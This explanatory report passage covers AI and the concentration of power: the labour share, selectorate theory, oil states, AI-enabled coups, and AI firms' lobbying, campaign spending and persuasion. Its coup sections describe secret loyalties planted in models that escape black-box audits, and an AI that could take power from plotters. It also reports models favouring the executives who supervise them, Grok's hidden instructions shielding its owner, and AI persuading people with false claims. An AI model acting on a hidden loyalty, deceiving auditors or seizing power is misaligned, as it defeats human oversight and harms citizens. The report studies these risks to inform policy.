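Labour could also keep its value because people want some things from other people. Trammell himself considers this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines a consumer who can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services such as concerts. With one unit of each available, 9% of the consumer's spending goes to human services. With ten units of machine-made goods and still one of human services, that share rises to 99%, because doubling the machine-made goods again would add almost no satisfaction, while a concert ticket would still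 add some.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the end. Things other than human work will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, and governments in an arms race will always want more weapons. People also have limited time, so excellent machine-made entertainment could crowd out concerts by human performers even if those concerts were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%, so the sector would have to grow enormously to replace ordinary jobs.

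### Rulers who depend on few supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, an account of why it matters whether rulers need people's support. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler must keep. Rulers keep that support with private rewards for the coalition or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone.

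Suppose a ruler has $1 billion and could spend it on a water system worth $200 to each citizen. A ruler who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can instead give each of them $1 million, and they will prefer the cash. A ruler who needs 10 million voters could give each only $100, so the water system wins more support, even if this ruler is no kinder than the first.

AI might shrink the coalition in a dictatorship, because a ruler whose machines do the work of police, officials and engineers has fewer people to keep happy. (The next section covers soldiers and officials who refuse orders, which is a separate check.) In a democracy, electoral law determines the size of the coalition, and an unemployed voter counts as much as an employed one. Voters who lose their jobs would therefore stay in the coalition unless someone also took away their votes or made elections meaningless.

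The evidence for the theory is contested. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that its main statistical results came from a faulty method of separating the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy. The theory's founders accepted the criticism of the method, ran new tests and found that coalition size still mattered. Large coalitions and democratic institutions usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them produces the benefits.

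### The evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest we have to a real test, because their governments can live on money that citizens did little to earn. Drago and Laine also point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals but where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. This example is weak evidence, because most of the minerals are still in the ground and the country has been through devastating wars.

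Kevin Tsui used a better design in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011). Countries cannot choose how much oil lies under them, so he compared what happened to their political systems after discoveries of different sizes. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in the same year. They argued that many earlier studies had compared oil states with countries that differed from them in other ways, so they followed individual countries over long periods instead. They found that relying more on natural resources did not make a country more authoritarian, and in some of their tests it seemed to help democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold democracy back only after the 1970s, when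 governments took over the profits that foreign companies had been collecting. If they are right, the effect of income on democracy depends on who receives it as well as where it comes from.

Autocrats with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's provided generous public services because they faced a threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would have the same effect again, because AI surveillance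 and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each resident, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries already quite democratic did not.

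That reply supports the optimists' case at least as much. Several of the countries most likely to be rich in AI, including the United States, were democracies long before they had it. Norway is still a limited test, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue and the country depends on its citizens' work.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

The comparison with oil states understates the danger of AI in one respect. An oil state still needs engineers, doctors and soldiers, while sufficiently advanced AI could do all of those jobs. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia, where oil has supplied about 75% of state revenue, is trying to diversify partly for this reason. A state that relied on AI for its revenue would have less reason to diversify.

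The comparison with oil overstates the problem in other respects. Voters already have legal rights, which they keep if they lose their jobs, and they have time to use them before the machines arrive. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get them to work. Later sections discuss the taxes and funds that could replace wages.

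Much depends on how long institutions outlive the conditions that produced them. Drago and Laine think incentives eventually override institutions, and cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Power spread with the use of iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. But such changes took many generations, and a constitution can do a great deal of good in that time. If AI replaced most workers within a decade, institutions would have far less time to adapt, though people who wanted to dismantle them would also have less time.

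Trammell and Patel also offer a less comfortable reason for hope. People may have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs their work, and AI could put dangerous weapons such as engineered viruses within more people's reach. They suggest that, with some imagination, a society could keep real power widely shared after work has lost its value. But any arrangement based on the threat of destruction would endanger everyone, and a government with good surveillance would try hard to abolish it.

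### Jobs and pay in 2026

The American labour share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) reports an average of about 55.6% so far this decade. This official series covers businesses outside farming, so its level can't be compared with the economy-wide figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use.

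Small movements in the series also call for caution because the estimates can be revised. Earlier reports put the second quarter at 52.8% or 52.9%, so if the third quarter is now the record low, the Bureau of Labor Statistics must since have raised its second-quarter estimate.

AI is probably a minor cause of the decline in US workers' share of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decades-long fall to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with AI as a possible recent cause. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *I don’t think there’s a floor*, that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. But he saw no lower limit to the labour share if a limited number of firms kept collecting the gains.

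Employment looks weak but has not collapsed. UA.News reports that unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026 and that employers created only 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. The Tribune reports that layoffs stayed at about 1.6 million in September, while 3.4 million people quit.

Slow hiring without mass layoffs fits the first stage of Drago and Laine's account. It also fits a fall in the number of people available to hire, and UA.News reports an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. Figures for the whole economy cannot separate the two explanations. Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that AI could displace 6–7% of jobs while firms adopt it, but nine in ten executives in the survey described earlier had seen no effect on employment at their own firms.

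Pay has continued to rise, though more slowly than output. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0%, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Wages also rise more slowly than output in the elasticity-2 example, but the labour share there falls by 47 percentage points. The American labour share is less than 3 points below its average for the decade.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that figure rose towards the share that oil provides in Norway, or the larger share it provides in Saudi Arabia, governments would have begun to depend much less on their citizens' work.

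## How a small group could use AI to take over a government

A government needs people to carry out its orders, and so does anyone who wants to seize it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or go to the press. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize state power illegitimately by using AI systems in place of those people. Nobody has attempted one, so the case for worrying about it relies on predictions about AI systems that do not yet exist, as well as on what political scientists know about ordinary coups.

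### Why coups have needed many people

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines why some coups succeed and others fail, using data he compiled on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. He rejects the view that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Soldiers are reluctant to shoot each other and afraid of ending up on the losing side. But they can hardly tell which side is losing during a coup, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out, so they act on what they expect other soldiers to do.

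Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and 2 points, from guilt, for backing a coup. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, the officer loses 10p points on average by backing the government and 10(1 − p) + 2 by backing the coup. The officer does better to back the coup whenever p is above 60%. A coup can therefore succeed even though most officers dislike it, if each believes that the rest will go along. Plotters have often seized the main radio station to spread that belief.

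If the guilt subtracts more than 10 points, though, the officer will resist no matter how likely the coup is to succeed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Plotters also need civilians to cooperate after they seize power. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country.

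### AI staff who obey one leader

Forethought identifies three ways AI could remove the need for supporters. The most direct is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This would require AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, including the physical work. The state would have to use it widely, and its instructions would have to put one person's orders above the law.

If AI systems replaced the people who carry out a government's orders, those people could no longer check its power by refusing. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and left office, as did his deputy. The next official in line obeyed, but the departures caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order the first time. In the coup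 example, such a machine feels no guilt and fears no punishment, so it would follow orders regardless of what it expected the other machines to do.

Military AI could come to obey illegal orders without anyone planning a coup. Existing systems follow instructions, and human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. If armed forces remove the operators but still build AI to follow instructions, nobody will make that judgement. Forethought adds that a head of state could demand the AI's obedience as commander-in-chief, and that a threat of war could rush decisions about these systems.

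Telling machines to follow the law instead is hard because a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, and the machines need some rule for choosing between them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson considered what would happen if California illegally declared independence with wide public support. Today people would decide how to respond when the crisis came, but the designers of an automated army would have already determined its response, perhaps without realizing it.

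Some AI systems already seem to favour whoever supervises them. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on investment decisions, changing only the two sentences that told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The results suggest that models act to benefit the chief executive they report to, even at the organisation's expense. Making a bad investment is far less serious than helping with a coup, and developers' policies forbid helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately. But these were ordinary commercial models that nobody had trained to favour the chief executive.

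*PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality or language. It cites Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models favoured democratic values but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. A model that refuses an order in one setting may therefore obey it in another. None of this research tested how models behave when put in charge of soldiers or officials, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

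A leader would probably have to demand loyal machines openly, which would give opponents time to object. Legislators could insist that every order pass through several human officers. But the plotters might not need the whole army. Davidson thinks 10% of the AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Machines that cannot determine which orders are legal could plausibly do nothing by default, but any human soldiers still in service might fight.

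### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its stated purpose. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, except that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Forethought considers a developer's own executives the most likely to plant such a loyalty, ahead of officials and foreign governments.

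Someone would have to build this loyalty into a system without colleagues noticing. Outside testers would also have to miss it, and it would have to end up in the systems used by the government or military. At present the main check is the developer's staff, because many people work on each model and any of them could speak out. That check would disappear if AI did the research and only a few executives supervised it.

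In April 2025 Forethought judged that researchers could train AI systems to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports, however, that a secret loyalty that affects a model's behavior only under particular conditions can escape auditors who can question the model but not look inside it. Auditors may therefore need access that only the developer can give, and a dishonest executive would have a strong reason to withhold it.

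A milder bias may already exist in released products. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. A model could pick up such a bias from its training data without anyone intending it.

Nobody has shown that a secret loyalty could spread from a general-purpose model to a working army. Davidson told AXRP that he expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and he does not know whether one company could control them all. Military buyers already look for foreign sabotage. A plotter would also risk discovery years later, because someone might examine an old model with a better test.

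### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A few people might also have much stronger AI than everybody else. It would help them in a coup only if it excelled at skills such as political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and if their advantage lasted long enough to use. Plotters have always needed skilled helpers, any of whom might reveal the plot or change sides, and their opponents could recruit equally skilled people. With exclusive access to such AI, plotters would not need those helpers, and their opponents could not find equally capable help.

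Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. It counts them as 5 to 50 billion workers because the copies never sleep. Forethought assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, which may be far off.

This many AI workers would be of limited use in a coup if they were bad at politics. Davidson is more confident that AI will be good at persuasion than at strategy. Speaking from memory, he described an experiment in which AI-written posts on a Reddit debating forum ranked near the top percentile for changing people's minds. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected the study to remain unpublished because it had broken the forum's rules. Strategy is harder to teach because a political plan can take years to play out and nobody can run it again, whereas a computer program works or fails within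 seconds. Nobody has tested how well AI would do against experienced politicians.

The danger also depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and how widely it releases its models. A rival only a few months behind might be able to expose the plot. Davidson finds it unclear whether exclusive access to the best models would be enough without AI systems in government that are loyal to the plotter. He thinks a plotter would mainly use that access to get such systems adopted. Forethought also considers a leader who secretly builds a private army, which would be easier to hide if no human workers took part. But even automated factories need land, electricity and materials, all of which governments can monitor.

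### Company leaders and heads of state

The head of an AI company already has access to its best models, which a head of state would have to demand. But a company's leader has no authority over soldiers and would need to act in secret, while a head of state can openly ask for loyal machines. Davidson is not sure that American law would stop a president from doing so. The Constitution was clearly meant to limit presidential control of the armed forces, but its drafters did not foresee an army of robots.

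Companies have rarely overthrown governments. The best-known cases involve American fruit companies, which were rich firms operating in poor Central American countries and relied on other people's soldiers. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup. He explains that soldiers operate the weapons and that governments buy from several suppliers, so the manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and one dominant AI developer could end up designing all of these weapons.

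Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran a Russian mercenary company, came closer to taking over a government than any arms manufacturer has. He sent his men towards Moscow in June 2023 and gave up within a day. He had thousands of experienced fighters, but the regular army did not join him. According to Singh's theory, a coup will fail if other soldiers do not expect it to succeed.

A national project that merged the leading AI developers under government control would give the same few people the best AI and lawful authority over the armed forces. Forethought opposes such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

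### Slow erosion by elected leaders

Democracy can also end gradually, without a coup. An elected leader can fill the courts with loyalists, weaken the legislature and rewrite the law step by step until no check remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century that many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies have recently looked much less secure against this process than against military coups. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a slide all the way into dictatorship is still rare.

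AI could help such a leader even if it controlled no weapons. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns examined and leave supporters alone. AI systems could also replace the people who run elections, some of whom might otherwise refuse to falsify a count.

Opponents find it harder to coordinate against slow erosion than against a coup, when everyone can see tanks around the parliament and knows that the time to resist has come. If a leader removes one check on their power each year, each opponent has to guess which step the others will find intolerable, and people who resist too early may find themselves alone.

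Elections might even continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined voters who are growing richer and choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will still work on huge, fast AI workforces. The scenario assumes that voters remain content. If they didn't, they could still vote the government out, as long as the votes were counted honestly.

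### Who would resist

Rival firms could do more to stop a company's leader from seizing power than to stop a president. If two developers had similar capabilities, Davidson suggests, one company's AI could operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down, and each AI could check the other for secret loyalties. Against a president, even a firm with a better AI system would have no authority over government equipment. Foreign states could impose sanctions but would hesitate to intervene by force in a country with nuclear weapons.

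Courts depend on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If an army of machines already obeyed one person, the police would be outgunned and a judge's order would achieve little. Courts could do much more before such an army exists, by ruling that no single person may command one. Forethought worries that judges might give way to a popular president, but if they did rule against the president then, there would still be people to enforce the ruling.

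Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, which gives everyone else more time. Forethought argues that competition could speed up adoption once AI accelerates weapons research. A general whose enemy has faster machines may dismiss warnings about a coup as theoretical. This fear is reasonable, but the arms race would then come before the coup and give legislators a visible reason to act.

### Whether the AI would hand the country over

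An AI system that seized a country for a small group might keep power for itself. Filan argued that a company which has taught its AI to hide one loyalty should worry that it is hiding another. If the chance were even 5%, he said, the head of an AI company, who presumably has a comfortable life already, would have good reason not to try. Davidson replied that a company willing to release the system at all has already accepted much of this risk. He conceded that plotters would need to spread their AI through the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of losing control might stop them. That fear would not stop plotters who wrongly trusted their AI, and after the coup the AI might take power from them.

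Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans, though he describes the piece as a rough note. He observes that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. But an AI or a person who seized power would not be typical. The AI would have escaped its developers' control, and its values might be decent or completely alien. The person would probably be more ruthless than most people and might enjoy cruelty or revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI.

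Davidson also gives reasons to prefer a human ruler. Most people value happiness and friendship, and a dictator with great wealth and no remaining rivals would have less reason to hurt anyone. Future AI systems may be trained mainly on automated tasks that reward productivity, and could pursue goals that are worthless to people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that people in earlier debates had mostly considered human takeover the lesser evil. Davidson's evidence about kindness comes from early 2025 models that were answering people's requests, so we can learn little from it about how a much more capable system would behave once it no longer obeyed people.

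### How likely it is

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will lead in AI and that their executives will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If two such steps each have a 40% chance, the combined chance is 16%, which he treated as roughly in the same range as 10%. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company's leader and a head of state could each attempt a coup.

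The result depends heavily on the guesses. Guessing 20% for each step gives 4%, while guessing 60% gives 36%. Past coups do not narrow that range much, because all of them depended on human supporters. Davidson considers the risk much larger in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the checks that an American president would have to overcome.

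## The influence AI firms have over law and public opinion

An AI company can get much of what it wants from a government without a coup. It can lobby legislators, fund election campaigns, sell services that officials come to rely on, and supply the chatbots that people ask about politics. Most of this is legal in the United States, and firms already do it. Several writers therefore argue that power is already harmfully concentrated, and would be even if nobody ever built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

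### What the power consists of

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces AI firms' power to things they owned before chatbots became popular, such as data, computing infrastructure and routes to customers. Employers and government agencies use AI on people who cannot refuse it, for instance to set wages or enforce immigration law. AI Now thinks this does harm whether or not the technology works well. It also considers the firms' power fragile, because in 2025 it saw no profitable use for their models, either then or in the near future. That judgement looks doubtful because developers' revenue has since grown about threefold a year, although this growth does not show that they are profitable.

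In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) expect AI companies to try to capture the value that whole industries now create, and to spend some of it on overriding what voters want. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and obtained a settlement that let them build it.

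O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI executives also have the power to decide which issues the public debates. Executives who warn of a godlike machine and say only they can build it safely make themselves look indispensable. He thinks this draws attention away from people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

In Britain's early Industrial Revolution, output grew for decades while most workers' wages barely rose. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson credit the later wage gains largely to unions and political reform. They also treat persuasion as a form of power, as when Ferdinand de Lesseps, famous for the Suez Canal, convinced investors that he could dig a similar canal through Panama. About 22,000 people died and the company went bankrupt. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that admired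 technology leaders will likewise steer AI towards replacing and monitoring workers, because nobody with enough power will object.

### Lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company, and Amazon spent $17.9 million, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Both lobby on many subjects besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025.

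Specialist AI firms spend less on lobbying, but their spending is rising faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which designs AI chips, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The American watchdog group POGO gives a higher combined total of $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting. By POGO's count, the three spent 61% more than a year earlier. Meta's quarterly spending hardly changed over the same period, going from $5.8 million in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) to $5.9 million in Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

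These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million is roughly one forty-thousandth of what it raised in its share offering, so it could spend far more if it thought lobbying worked. The money already buys a lot of contact with legislators. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology and AI firms early in the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress.

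It is harder to show what the firms got in return for their lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions federal support for data centres and the end of a ban on selling advanced chips to China, but an administration that already favoured the industry might have done both anyway. The firms also disagree on some policies, since Nvidia wants to export its chips while Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls.

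### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited money on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. A central dispute is whether one set of federal AI rules should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

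NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for both networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report what some donors gave personally, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* takes Elon Musk's total from official filings. The rows overlap because some donors paid into Leading the Future.

| Spender | Amount | Side | Result | Basis |
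|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Republicans | His candidate for the Texas Senate seat lost | The Straits Times |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million | Mainly Republicans | Mixed | Miller and colleagues |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own count | Stricter AI rules | 10 of 17 candidates elected | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Light federal rules | 41 of 48 elected, two races undecided | NDTV Profit |
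| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly Republicans | Mixed | Miller and colleagues |

Leading the Future's success rate is misleading because many of its candidates held safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and counted the AI and cryptocurrency committees together. The committees' side lost nine of the 12 races that had a result by the next morning. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

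These losses are some evidence against the view that AI money can buy Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and several Democrats won by campaigning against data centres. But the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, so many of these candidates might have lost even if no AI money had been spent. We also can't tell from the results how many legislators kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target.

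### One bill in New York

In March 2025, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The legislature passed the bill in June. Technology companies and investors then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it.

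Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lobbying probably contributed to these changes, but Hochul also wanted the law to resemble one that California had just passed. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. The side that spent less won, so the result doesn't show that spending decided the race, but any legislator who writes a similar bill now knows they may face $8 million in opposition spending. Two others who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in Congress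 with Public First's help.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A company can also gain influence by becoming hard to replace. Suppose the hospital that stopped training radiologists expects to need its AI service for five years, and changing suppliers would require $3 million in new software and retraining. Its present supplier could charge up to $600,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the hospital money. As an example of suppliers using this position, AI Now cites cloud companies that automatically added AI features to office software and raised the price.

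Governments can also come to depend on a single company, with higher stakes. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. When Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, he refused. A company owner had thus decided whether a government could carry out a military operation. An army that relied on one developer's AI would be in a similar position.

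AI developers depend on suppliers too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and provided its computing power. O'Sullivan argues that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and anyone who followed him decided the outcome. The staff's threat to leave also mattered, but Microsoft's offer made it much more credible.

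This dependence could weaken. Schneier and Sanders point out that Chinese developers are making strong models cheaper to run and that people increasingly run small models on their own computers or phones. Customers would still have to pay to switch to such a model.

### What AI can talk people into

AI firms could influence opinion more directly through what their models tell people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic.

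The human persuaders, who competed for cash prizes, included world debating champions and professional canvassers. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to the comparison group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
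| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it. They did as well as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which were which.

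In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect of the human persuaders on opinions, or any effect on a new decision to donate.

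None of this research measured votes. The participants were paid to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to do so just before an election, and each point of opinion change among them became a point of vote share. The overall result would move by about 0.6 points (0.05 × 12.9). If the conversations had happened months earlier, it would move by about 0.1 points. Shifts this small could decide a very close election but few others. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

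They also point out that even if every campaign had the same AI, its developer could gain influence by deciding which positions the AI will produce arguments for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich opponent, if the developer let the charity use the AI.

### Models that favour their makers

Some evidence suggests that models already favour the people who build them. The most direct is Finke and Casper's finding that some AI systems play down controversies about their creators. In February 2025, users discovered that the hidden instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. That July, Willison and others noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

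Users noticed both problems because Grok showed some of the steps behind its answers. A bias from training would leave no such line. These cases show that a developer can easily bias a model's answers, but they don't establish that this has changed many people's minds. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue, so those results don't establish it either.

### Does talk of catastrophe help the firms?

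Critics of the AI industry often see warnings about superintelligence as part of its influence. Schneier and Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful, even though their allies spend money on opposite sides of the safety debate. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors.

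The critics disagree about what the firms gain. O'Sullivan thinks talk of catastrophe helps them avoid regulation, while Schneier's earlier essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, suggests that it helps them obtain regulation that start-ups can't afford. Each could be right about different firms. But if spending for and against regulation both count as marketing, it is hard to see how a sincere company could prove the critics wrong. A profitable warning can also be true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, give similar warnings and do not run any of these companies.

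Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not cover legislators, who have limited time and may well have to choose which risks to address.

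O'Sullivan's criticism also fits some warnings better than others. Warnings about a rogue machine can make executives look like humanity's guardians. But Forethought, in its work on AI-enabled coups, treats the same executives as the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems, which doesn't help their public image.

Schneier's earlier essay argues that society can deal with more than one problem at a time, and many of the same checks would help with both. AI Now wants companies to stop evaluating their own products. Outside examiners with proper access could check those products for secret loyalties as well as unfair decisions about benefits. Limits on political money would also help with both, since legislators who owe their seats to AI donors are less likely to forbid one person from commanding an automated army.

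The agreement does not extend to who should have powerful AI. Schneier and Sanders want a publicly controlled alternative to the companies' models, while AI Now opposes building ever larger models at all. People who mainly fear catastrophic misuse may prefer to keep the strongest models away from the public, which would leave those models with the few firms that already have them.

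## How stories about enemies affect cooperation between rivals

People who fear what someone else would do with the most powerful AI often try to build it first. A race narrative is the claim that a dangerous opponent is competing to build advanced AI and must not win. AI founders have believed this about each other, and American companies and officials now say it about China. Anyone who accepts the claim has a reason to skip precautions and resist regulation, including rules that would stop a few people from controlling AI. The claim may be true, and companies competing for customers and investors might race even if nobody made it.

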